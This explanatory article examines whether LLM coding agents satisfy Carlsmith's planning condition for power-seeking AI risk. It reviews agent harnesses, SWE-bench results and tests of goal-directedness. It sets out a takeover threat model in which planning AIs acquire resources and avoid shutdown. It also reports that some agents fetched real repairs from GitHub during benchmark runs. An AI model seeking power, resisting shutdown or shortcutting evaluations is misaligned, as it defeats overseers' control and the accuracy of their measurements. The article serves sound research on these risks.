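# Do coding agents plan? Software-engineering agents and the planning condition in arguments about power-seeking AI

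## What the planning condition requires

Coding agents are programs that write and repair software with little step-by-step direction from a person. Each uses a language model, a neural network that learned from a very large body of text and code to predict what comes next in a document, which also lets it produce text and code of its own. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's requests to read files, edit them or run commands, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the model submits its work. Given a bug report, an agent will typically search the project, settle on a suspected cause, change some code, run the tests and try again if they fail. This looks much like planning, but the model may only be completing patterns it met many times in training, with error messages and test results largely determining what it does next.

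The difference matters outside software engineering because a well-known argument about catastrophic risk from AI applies only to systems that plan. Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument and stated the condition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

### Repositories, tests and SWE-bench

A repository is the folder that holds a software project's source code, tests and configuration. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the project and checks the outcome. For example, a test might pass if a calendar function accepts 29 February in a leap year and fail otherwise.

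SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from the public history of twelve popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task is based on a case where a user reported a problem (an "issue") and a developer repaired it and added tests for the repair. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, but not the developer's tests. It submits a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs the hidden tests. Those that failed before the developer's repair must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. There is no partial credit, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. SWE-bench Verified keeps 500 tasks that human reviewers judged to be fairly specified and tested, Lite is a sample of 300 that costs less to run, and Pro is a later set with larger changes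 across more projects. In every version the score depends only on whether the tests pass, so an agent that had memorised the developer's repair from its training data would score the same as one that worked the repair out.

### The argument behind the condition

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070 (1) it will become possible and financially feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan; (2) people will have strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, which he suggests could mean a trillion dollars' worth; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential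 catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. The systems he has in mind share three properties. *Advanced capability* means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* is the planning condition. *Strategic awareness* means that the models they use in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

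The argument includes a planning condition because planning connects a flawed objective to power-seeking. A system that chooses actions for their effect on some goal has a reason to collect resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. A system that doesn't plan lacks that reason, although it can still do harm. Carlsmith's comparison is nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. Planning is not enough to complete the argument, however. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claims that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank.

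Strategic awareness is a separate condition, and a coding agent could plan without it. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a planner, although it models only the game of Go. A strategically aware planner could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use that knowledge in making its plans. An agent that considers only the repository when planning lacks strategic awareness, as AlphaGo does, even if its language model can discuss power fluently when asked.

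### How demanding the definition is

Carlsmith defines agentic planning as a system's making and executing plans "in pursuit of objectives" and "on the basis of models of the world". His paradigm is the kind of human thinking involved in planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then felling it. He says we tend to picture such thinking as having a model of which actions cause which outcomes, and choosing actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria.

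Carlsmith asks for less than that picture might suggest. Some people dispute that humans really think this way, but he requires only that they do something "close enough" for an observer to predict their behaviour, at least sometimes, with the picture in mind. He holds machines to the same standard. He puts no specific constraint on the algorithm or the form of representation. The objective need not be an explicit function, and it need not be simple, long-term or constant. The system need not plan in every situation or learn while it works. Two further allowances matter for coding agents. A system still qualifies if it plans only when given a task and has no standing objectives between tasks. A planner may also consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself, so if a coding agent plans, the planner could be the model and the harness together.

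He counts as planners MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves, and, as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills. He is unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It executes complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he cannot tell whether it does something close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on them. He is also undecided about large text predictors like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, since their output need not reveal whether anything like planning went into producing it. A system that writes an excellent business plan on request, but doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions, is not a planner in his sense.

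The AlphaStar case fits a little awkwardly with the "close enough" standard. If only prediction matters, AlphaStar's long and flexible play should help settle whether it plans. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the relevant predictions include ones about untried situations, where a system that considers consequences would behave differently from one that merely has many good habits.

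Carlsmith also warns against deciding such cases by what we call the behaviour. Planning a journey is not a reflex like pulling a hand off a hot stove, but it still consists of simpler steps, as all complex thinking does. Finding that a behaviour consists of heuristics therefore does not show that it isn't planning. The pattern-completion account of coding agents is a real rival to the planning account only if it predicts failures that the planning account does not.

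### Objective, model, plan, execution

The definition has four parts, which a bug report can illustrate. Suppose a user complains that a calendar program loses appointments on 29 February. The objective is for the program to keep them, or perhaps only for the tests to pass; which of these an agent pursues is a separate question. The model of the world covers the repository and how it responds to change, including which function stores dates, which others call it, and what altering it would break. The plan is a sequence of steps from the current code to the objective, such as reproducing the fault, tracing it, changing the function and running the tests again. Execution means carrying out those steps, noticing when a result differs from what the plan assumed, and revising the plan while keeping the same objective.

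An agent can have some of these parts and lack others. It might write out a sensible plan and then ignore it. It might follow steps that the designers of its harness wrote for it, or reach a working patch by trial and error with no idea what any single edit would do. The phrases "in pursuit of" and "on the basis of" in Carlsmith's definition also require the parts to connect, so the plan has to serve the objective and draw on the agent's model of the world.

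### How Carlsmith later tightened it

Carlsmith has since broken the condition down, first in a post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, and then in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The essay lists four "agency prerequisites" for an AI to seek power in problematic and unintended ways. The AI must be able to search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and execute them. Planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. It must behave coherently enough over time to carry out the plan it chooses now, which people fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't go. And the plans it considers must include one that involves gaining power.

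The essay makes explicit that planning must drive behaviour, which the 2021 report implied by excluding systems that merely generate plans. It also explains the reason more clearly. A language model may produce a decent business plan, Carlsmith writes in a footnote, but it does not choose its words by predicting their consequences and comparing these with other consequences it might prefer. The report required that a system execute plans, and coherence adds a requirement about how steadily it does so. The requirement that the search include power-seeking plans goes well beyond the planning condition. It belongs with strategic awareness but is stricter, since a system could understand what power would bring and never consider a plan to get it. The earlier post gives the example of a person who is asked to fetch coffee and does not consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it.

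Carlsmith also sets conditions on motivation. Some part of the system's motivation must concern outcomes in the world, which is close to the original "objectives". It must also reach far enough into the future for power to be useful, which is a new condition. In his example, a coding task is due in ten minutes, so breaking into extra computers might help in principle, but there may not be time. Finally, power-seeking has to be the better option overall by the system's own criteria. A coding agent could therefore fully satisfy the 2021 definition and still be far from the kind of system the argument is about.

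### Three readings of the condition

The evidence needed to show that a coding agent meets the condition depends on how one reads it. This reference distinguishes three readings, a division Carlsmith does not make. On the *behavioural reading*, a system meets the condition if it adapts its actions to reach an assigned goal across varied obstacles. The *representational reading* also requires internal states that track the environment and how it changes. The *causal reading* further requires that the system choose its actions because of what those states predict. The "close enough" standard of 2021 most resembles the behavioural reading, while the later footnote about choosing words by their consequences suggests the causal one.

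A thermostat and a chess program show how the behavioural, representational and causal readings differ. A thermostat adapts in a limited sense, since it holds a room at 20 degrees as the weather changes. But it has only one switch, and when the boiler breaks it can only keep signalling for heat. A chess program reaches its goal against opponents who keep creating new obstacles, so it passes the behavioural reading, which the thermostat barely does. The gap is wider on the representational reading, because the thermostat registers the current temperature but nothing about how its switch affects it, whereas the program stores the position and the rules by which each move changes it. Suppose the program plays its first ten moves from an opening book, a stored table of recommended replies. During those moves it still stores the position and could work out where any move would lead, but it plays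 what the table lists, so it passes the behavioural and representational readings and fails the causal one. It passes all three once the book runs out and it starts to search ahead for the move with the best predicted result, though an opponent might not notice the change. On the pattern-completion account, coding agents always act as the program does during its opening moves, without using predicted results to choose what to do.

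Researchers can test the behavioural reading without access to a model's internals. They can take a bug that an agent has fixed, then rename files, move the faulty function, disable the usual test command or reword the report, while keeping the task equally hard. If the agent still reaches a working fix, changing its approach where necessary, that supports the reading. If its success rate drops sharply after changes that would not hinder a programmer, that counts against it. This method shares a weakness with behavioural tests in general. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that a right answer can come from genuinely tracking a situation, but equally from memorised test items or a surface cue.

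Testing the representational reading requires examining the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those activations. For a coding agent, the property might be which function raises the error, or whether a certain test would pass if someone ran it now. No file the agent has read should state the property explicitly, because the probe might then only be detecting the text. If the probe works on repositories it wasn't trained on, and its output changes correctly after each edit, that would favour the representational reading. If its output stays the same while the code changes, that would count against it. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of decoding it from the model, and that a model may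 carry information it never uses.

Only an intervention can address that second caution and properly test the causal reading. The clearest example, recounted by van Duijn and colleagues, is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on sequences of Othello moves. Researchers found that a probe could recover the whole board from the model's activations. When they edited that internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. The matching experiment on a coding agent would alter whatever internal state encodes that a test now passes, then check whether the agent submits its patch or keeps editing. If its next action follows the altered state, that supports the causal reading. If it does not, the agent may have a model of the repository and still be following a memorized routine. For commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot access,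 a weaker substitute is to replace a prediction in the agent's written reasoning with its opposite and see whether the action changes.

Almost nobody has run experiments of this kind on agents. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues found that evidence from inside the model was mostly absent for language-model agents, partly because the work requires access to a model's weights, which largely limits it to small models and narrow tasks.

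*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied all three kinds of test to a single agent and shows that their results can diverge. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, had to steer through text mazes to a goal square. Its behaviour held up when the researchers rotated or mirrored the mazes, and it fetched a key to open a door in every run that required one. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, which would be pattern completion in an agent that mostly pursues its goal.

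Probes then recovered an approximate map of the maze from the activations. A non-linear probe identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and a linear one did much worse. The map helps to explain the agent's mistakes, since on average 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the decoded map. A decoder could also predict some of the agent's coming moves, but its accuracy fell quickly for later ones. It got the next five moves right about 7 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. The causal evidence was the weakest, because transplanting activations from altered mazes changed the agent's choices only when Arghal and colleagues did it across all layers at once. They call the causal link an open challenge. The agent therefore does well on the behavioural reading and gets partial support on the representational one, but the causal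 one remains undecided. The task was also far simpler than software repair, and the agent could see the whole maze.

A mathematical result brings the behavioural and representational readings closer together. Richens and colleagues proved, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), that any agent able to generalise across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a model of its world. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training language models to simulate the environments in which agents work, interprets this to mean that general-purpose agents need world models. The theorem does not apply to a coding agent that succeeds only in familiar kinds of repository, so an agent's performance in unfamiliar ones is relevant to both readings.

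### Are present agents goal-directed?

The dispute over whether today's language-model agents pursue goals is partly about which of these tests to apply. Those who say yes tend to point to what the agents do and how their designers build them. In 2021 Carlsmith described the AI systems of the day as some combination of non-planning and strategically unaware. In his later essay he holds that existing agents already plan, act on their plans, stay coherent and aim at outcomes, "at least in weak forms", and he expects stronger forms by default because companies want systems that can be handed a week-long coding project. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) credits language agents with being able to take on open-ended objectives, generate their own subgoals and devise plans of several steps, though it concedes that existing systems struggle with reliability. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further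 and describes them as full-fledged planning agents. Its main example is a simulated town whose characters store their experiences in a memory, reflect on them, and each day form and revise a detailed plan based on their beliefs and desires. This is good evidence that such systems produce plans and keep track of them, but weaker evidence that the model's own predictions steer what happens next, because the harness asks for the plan and feeds it back.

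The doubts concern what is inside the system. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves "true agency" for a persistent internal objective that could survive changes in prompting and evaluation conditions, and suggests that establishing it may require learning through interaction with the physical world. This is stricter than Carlsmith's condition, which a system can meet with an objective that lasts only as long as its task. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, notes more cautiously that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models that produce text one piece at a time lack a model of the world in principle, which is why he proposes a different architecture. Othello-GPT is some evidence against the claim in that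 strong form, though a board of 64 squares is much simpler than a repository with thousands of files.

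## How a coding agent works through a task

A language model bases each reply only on its training and the text it is given. So at every step, besides carrying out the model's requests, the harness has to send it a record of what has happened so far.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, the coding agent made by Bolin's employer, OpenAI. Before the model does anything, the harness assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, definitions of the tools the model can use, a note on which folders the model may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model's context is this prompt plus everything the harness adds to it later.

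1. Send the whole context to the model.
2. Receive its reply, which holds some reasoning and then either a *tool call*, meaning a request for an action such as running a command, or a closing message.
3. If the reply is a closing message, stop.
4. Otherwise, carry out the action.
5. Add the reply and the output of the action, including any error message, to the end of the context.
6. If the context has grown too long, shorten it.
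7. If the run has used up its allowance of steps, time or money, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

The model usually ends its own run. In Codex, a message like "I added the architecture.md you asked for" stops the loop because it contains no tool call, and the loop doesn't check that the work is finished. The limits in step 7 are part of the harness, and evaluators set them so that a model that is making no progress eventually stops.

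Codex sends the full conversation history with every request so that OpenAI's servers do not have to store it. Anything the model worked out earlier can therefore affect its next action only through the context. The model must either write its plan there or work it out again from the record of what it has done. Codex also passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it in encrypted form, with a readable summary for the user, so an outside researcher who reads the trajectory may miss part of the plan.

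### One bug from report to patch

An invented run on the calendar program that loses appointments on 29 February can serve as an example. Three files matter: `dates.py` holds the calendar rules, `storage.py` saves and loads appointments, and `birthdays.py` produces reminders.

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, its tools and the user's report: "Appointments on 29 February 2028 disappear when I reopen the calendar." An *objective* is now present, and it came from the user.
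2. The model asks for a search for the word "leap". The harness returns one match, a function called `is_leap_year` in `dates.py`.
3. The model writes that this function probably treats 2028 as an ordinary year, so the program discards the date as impossible. This looks like the beginning of a *model of the program*, because it connects a piece of code with something the user saw. It also makes a prediction, that the function will return `False` for 2028.
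4. The model requests a command that runs the function on 2028. The output is `True`, which refutes the hypothesis.
5. The model writes that the leap-year rule is sound and that the program must lose the appointment while saving or loading it. It lists what to do next: write a test that reproduces the fault, find where the entry goes missing, repair the code, and run all the tests. Here the agent makes its first *revision* and writes down its first explicit *plan*.
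6. It writes the reproduction test, which saves appointments for 28 and 29 February 2028, loads them again and checks that both are there. Only the one for the 28th comes back.
7. It opens the saved file and finds both entries, so the fault must lie in loading. It then reads `storage.py`. Each year has its own file, in which an entry gives only the month and day, and the loader passes the text "02-29" to a function called `parse_day`. Python assumes the year 1900 when a date has none. Since 1900 was not a leap year, the conversion fails, and the loader silently skips the entry. The *model of the program* now explains why only the 29th disappears.
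8. It edits `parse_day` to require a year and has the loader supply the right one. The reproduction test passes.
9. It runs all the tests, and one for birthdays fails, because `birthdays.py` also uses `parse_day` and doesn't give it a year. The agent makes a second *revision*: the year becomes optional, and the default is 2000, which was a leap year. The objective has not changed.
10. All the tests pass. The model writes a closing message that describes the repair, and the loop stops.

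The run seems to include every part of Carlsmith's definition, and an observer could predict much of it by assuming that the agent was planning. But one would also expect much of this from a system that had read thousands of bug reports. "Leap" is the obvious word to search for, programming guides commonly recommend reproducing a fault before repairing it, and at step 4 the agent could see from the program's output that its hypothesis was wrong. Step 9 is better evidence, because an agent that worked out the consequences of its edit in advance would have searched for other uses of `parse_day` before changing it. This one learned of the problem from a failing test, and without a test for birthdays it would have submitted a patch that broke them.

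The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's internal abilities, the infrastructure that a harness provides, and the code that an agent writes for its own use during a run. In the calendar example, the user supplied the objective, and the harness supplied the tools and ran the commands. The model produced the hypotheses, the plan and the revisions. It also wrote the reproduction test, which belongs to the survey's third category. Real harnesses can contribute much more than this one did, and researchers have measured how much difference the harness makes.

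### SWE-agent

SWE-agent, which a team at Princeton University released in March 2024, was an early attempt to design the harness to suit the model. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new kind of computer user with their own needs. Human programmers rarely work in just a shell, the plain text interface for running commands, because they have editors that colour the code and flag mistakes. The team built something comparable for a model and called it an agent-computer interface.

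At each step the model writes a thought and one command. It can use shell commands as well as search commands that look for a file name or phrase and return at most 50 matches. If there are more, the harness displays a message telling the model to narrow the search. A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time and gives the number of lines above and below. An edit command replaces a range of lines and shows the result. Before accepting an edit, the harness runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors without executing it. If the edit would break the file's syntax, the harness discards it and displays the error with a message to try again. To save space, the harness shortens all but the five most recent outputs to one line each.

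Yang and colleagues then removed or altered the components one at a time and ran the agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the model throughout.

| Version of the interface | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete interface | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No linter | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
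| Search shows results one at a time | 12.0% |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The oddest result is for search. Stepping through matches one by one, as people do in a text editor, was worse than having no special search, because the model looked at every match until it ran short of money or context. Small differences in this table deserve little weight, since one percentage point is only three tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites repeated runs of unchanged agents on SWE-bench Verified in which scores differed by up to 6 points. Losing the editor or falling back on the shell lowered scores by slightly more than that.

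These components make each action easier to carry out or harder to get wrong, but the model still has to choose what to do next. The harness could help somewhat with that choice by including a demonstration of the commands in the prompt. The shell-only agent scored 11.0 per cent with a demonstration and 7.3 per cent without one.

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47 per cent of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench. The best earlier system, which retrieved some relevant files and wrote a patch without running anything, resolved 3.8 per cent. Both figures are now out of date, but the gap was early evidence that letting a model act and see the results improves its repairs.

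Other harnesses of the time gave the model more direction. Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel (2024), in *RepairAgent*, used the weaker GPT-3.5 to repair Java programs. In early experiments the model often explored aimlessly, so they added states modelled on how a developer works: understand the bug, collect information, try a fix, done. Each state gave the model a different selection of tools, and it had to state a hypothesis about the bug before leaving the first state. It could later go back and replace that hypothesis with another. RepairAgent fixed 164 of 835 bugs, though by default the harness told it exactly which lines were at fault. The harness outlined a plan and the model filled it in, whereas the harness in Agentless, another system from 2024, fixed the whole sequence in advance.

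### mini-SWE-agent

By 2025 SWE-agent's designers had come to doubt that much of their interface was still needed. On the project page for mini-SWE-agent they ask, "What if our agent was 100x simpler, and still worked nearly as well?" The new harness has no viewer, editor or search commands. The model's only tool is the Bash shell, and each command runs independently of the last. The harness never shortens the history, which grows until the run ends. In *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, a developer's reading of the code, Gulati (2025) counts about 100 lines in the core loop.

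Mini-SWE-agent scored 65 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, according to the SWE-bench news page, and its project page now reports more than 74 per cent with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing these scores with SWE-agent's 12 per cent exaggerates the progress, because Verified leaves out tasks that reviewers thought unfair or underspecified. Still, a model with only a shell resolved just 11 per cent of SWE-bench Lite in 2024. The shell has hardly changed since then, so most of the improvement must have come from the models. The benchmark's maintainers now use mini-SWE-agent to compare models because the agent itself contributes so little to the results.

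Liu and Han tested this directly by running seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. They ran the agents offline because, in early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real repair from GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged agent. Changing the model altered 26 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own model, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, the slightly older Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score, a much smaller change than GPT-4 Turbo showed without an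 editor.

A harness can still matter for a particular model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not resume replies that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The harness may have mattered more generally for older models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 63.2 per cent with SWE-agent's tools, although settings differed between its sources. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, treats the harness as part of what a score measures and cites practitioners who saw Claude Opus 4.5's score change by 4 to 10 points between harnesses. Reruns with the same harness can produce a 4-point difference, but probably not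 a 10-point one.

For current models on these benchmarks, then, the agent's competence seems to lie mostly in the model, so clever harness design is unlikely to be creating an appearance of planning in a model that does none. This does not show that the model plans, since memorised repair routines would be in the model too. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on trajectories from one harness lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another, which fits the memorised-routine account rather well. General-purpose models varied far less, and Liu and Han found that the same model mostly edits the same files whichever tools it has.

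Whether a run succeeds may depend more on the task than on the model or the harness. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three open-weight models each attempted 642 tasks in three harnesses. The task explained 32 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7 per cent and the harness 0.3 per cent. This is partly because the three models were fairly similar and some tasks are harder than others. But it is also what one would expect if the structure of the problem largely determined the outcome, with any capable model solving the accessible ones.

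### What the terminal tools add

Most programmers use these systems as products that run in a terminal, the window where they type shell commands. The best known are Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose terminal program is open source. OpenCode is one of the widely deployed open-source alternatives, according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). All three send the model far more instruction than mini-SWE-agent does. Liu and Han measured the fixed text that precedes every request and found about 16,600 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

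Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. The phases blend together, and the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Anthropic says that phrases such as "Claude decides" refer to the model, while the harness provides the tools and manages what the model sees. But the features that look most like planning divide the work between the model and the harness in different ways.

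In plan mode, Claude Code explores the repository and proposes a plan without editing the source files. The user can correct the plan before any code changes. The harness requires planning to come before editing, but the model writes the plan. An agent's planning in this mode is therefore little evidence about whether it would plan unprompted.

*To-do lists.* Codex gives the model a tool called `update_plan`, which takes a plan and, optionally, an explanation. Claude Code has had a similar tool, TodoWrite. PromptLayer's *Claude Code behind the scenes of the master agent loop*, a software company's blog post and so a weaker source than the makers' documentation, reports that the model often calls TodoWrite first on tasks with several steps. The model lists the items with a status and a priority for each, and rewrites the whole list whenever something changes. In both tools, the model does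 the planning and the harness stores the plan. Since the model sees only its context, the written list can bring the plan back to its attention dozens of steps later. The model also decides when to mark an item as completed, so the list doesn't prove that the work followed it.

The model in Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, which is another run of the loop with its own context. The subagent might read thirty files to find where a program handles payments. The main agent receives only a summary, which leaves room in its context for other work. The model divides up the task, and the harness keeps the contexts separate. If there is a planner here, it is spread over several runs, none of which has all the information, and Carlsmith's definition allows for this.

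*Compaction.* When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the harness replaces the history with something shorter. Claude Code uses a summary that keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a file called `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Codex uses a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, which according to Bolin preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Compaction affects whether a plan survives, so whether an agent meets Carlsmith's later requirement that it stay coherent long enough to carry out its plan depends partly on the harness, at least on long tasks. Compaction may matter less on benchmark bugs. Without it, 11 of 45 runs by Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent overflowed their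 context, but most of these were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses.

Claude Code also comes with bundled skills, such as one for debugging. Unlike a built-in command, which executes fixed logic, a skill gives the model a detailed prompt and leaves it to organise the work. The harness therefore supplies part of the plan as written advice, and the model decides how to apply it.

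Planning support of this kind seems to help weaker models most. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested four models on two benchmarks, keeping the loop fixed while varying the planning component, the tools and the handling of context. Planning support raised the success of the weaker models. It changed the success of the stronger models very little and mainly saved money by changing where their runs stopped.

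## Where the plan comes from and whether agents follow it

A coding agent may search a repository, reproduce a fault, edit the code and run the tests without having worked out that order for that particular bug. A harness can fix the sequence and use the model only to fill in each step. A prompt can list the steps but leave the model free to depart from them. Or the model may have practised the routine so often in training that it needs no list. The trajectories can look much the same in all three cases. One way to find out whether agents ever choose an order to suit the bug is to change the prescribed order and see how they respond.

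### A fixed pipeline

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether repairing software required an agent. They thought the models of the time did poorly when left to choose their own actions. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns, choosing from many actions each time, and a mistake in an early turn could spoil the later ones. Their system, Agentless, goes through the same stages for every issue, and the model never chooses what happens next.

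1. *Localise.* The program shows the model the issue and a tree of the repository's file names, and asks which files look suspicious. A separate search ranks files by how closely their text resembles the issue. The program keeps the three likeliest files, shows the model only the headers of their classes and functions, and asks which of these matter. It then shows those in full and asks where to edit, four times over, which gives four sets of locations.
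2. *Repair.* The model writes ten patches for each set of locations, 40 in all.
3. *Validate.* The model writes up to 40 reproduction tests. The program throws out any that fail to show the fault in the unrepaired code and picks the most common of the rest. It keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then those that also pass the reproduction test, and submits whichever patch occurs most often among the survivors.

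In the previous section's calendar example, making `parse_day` require a year broke the birthday reminders. The agent read the failing test and changed its patch. Agentless would instead drop that patch and submit another of its 40, if one of them left the reminders working.

Agentless, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, resolved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 32.0 per cent, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with the same model resolved 18.3 per cent at $2.53. The best open-source agent in the comparison, AutoCodeRover-v2, resolved 30.7 per cent. Some commercial systems resolved more, up to 43.0 per cent, but their makers had not released the code. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless scored 38.8 per cent with GPT-4o and SWE-agent 23.2 per cent.

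Much of this success came from generating many patches and using tests to choose among them. When Xia and colleagues submitted the most common patch, they resolved 77 tasks. Filtering with the existing tests raised that to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. For 126 tasks, at least one of the 40 patches was correct. The reproduction tests were unreliable, since 213 of them showed the fault in the original code but only 94 of those then accepted the developer's own repair. Some of the tasks were also easier than they look. The issue contained the exact repair in 4.3 per cent of tasks and described the complete solution in words in another 9.7 per cent, and around half of the issues named the file to change.

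In 2024 Agentless, a fixed pipeline that never decided what to do next, resolved about a third of a standard benchmark, more than the open-source agents did, so a similar score was no evidence that an agent planned. When the issue gave no clue where the fault was, the commercial agents did better than Agentless, and Xia and colleagues attributed this to the agents' more complex search tools. Such tasks also need a search in which each step depends on what the last one found, and a fixed pipeline can't do that.

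Free agents have since taken the top scores, but differences in the underlying models make the designs hard to compare. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50.8 per cent on Verified, within the range of 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for other systems using that model. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a study of 178 leaderboard entries, still found both agentic and non-agentic designs competitive. The highest score in the survey is 82.0 per cent, for the free agent mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.7. The survey's latest score for Agentless is 42.0 per cent with DeepSeek V3, against 70.0 per cent for mini-SWE-agent with the later DeepSeek V3.2, and much of that gap could come from the newer model. A fair test would run both designs with the same 2026 model.

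Some systems still use fixed workflows, such as *TDFlow* (2025), which, like Agentless, does not let the model decide future actions. But *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a paper on training models to repair software, notes that such pipelines adapt poorly when a repair needs several rounds of incremental changes. This is probably the better reason to expect agents that choose their own actions to outperform fixed workflows on harder work.

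### A plan in the prompt

SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source agent OpenHands let the model choose each action but recommend an order of work in the prompt. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured whether models follow it in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 SWE-agent trajectories from four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. The standard plan in SWE-agent's prompt has four phases: *navigate* the repository to find the relevant code, *reproduce* the bug with a new test, *patch* the code and *validate* the patch with new or repeated tests.

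A program labelled every action with its phase. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the agreement was almost perfect. They computed three numbers between 0 and 1 from the labels.

- *Plan phase compliance* (PPC) is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the run.
- *Plan order compliance* (POC) is the share of the phases that come in the right relative order, judged by when each first appears. An agent may go back to a phase later without penalty.
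- *Plan phase fidelity* (PPF) is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run taken together. It falls when the agent does things the plan does not mention.

The overall score is their geometric mean, PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3), so it is zero if any of the three is zero.

A run that only navigates and patches covers two of the four phases, so its PPC is 0.5. Those two phases come in the right order, but the formula divides by all four, so POC is also 0.5. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so PPF is 1. The overall score is the cube root of 0.25, about 0.63, which seems high for a run with no testing. A run that goes through all four phases but starts reproducing before it navigates has a POC of 0.75 and an overall score of 0.91.

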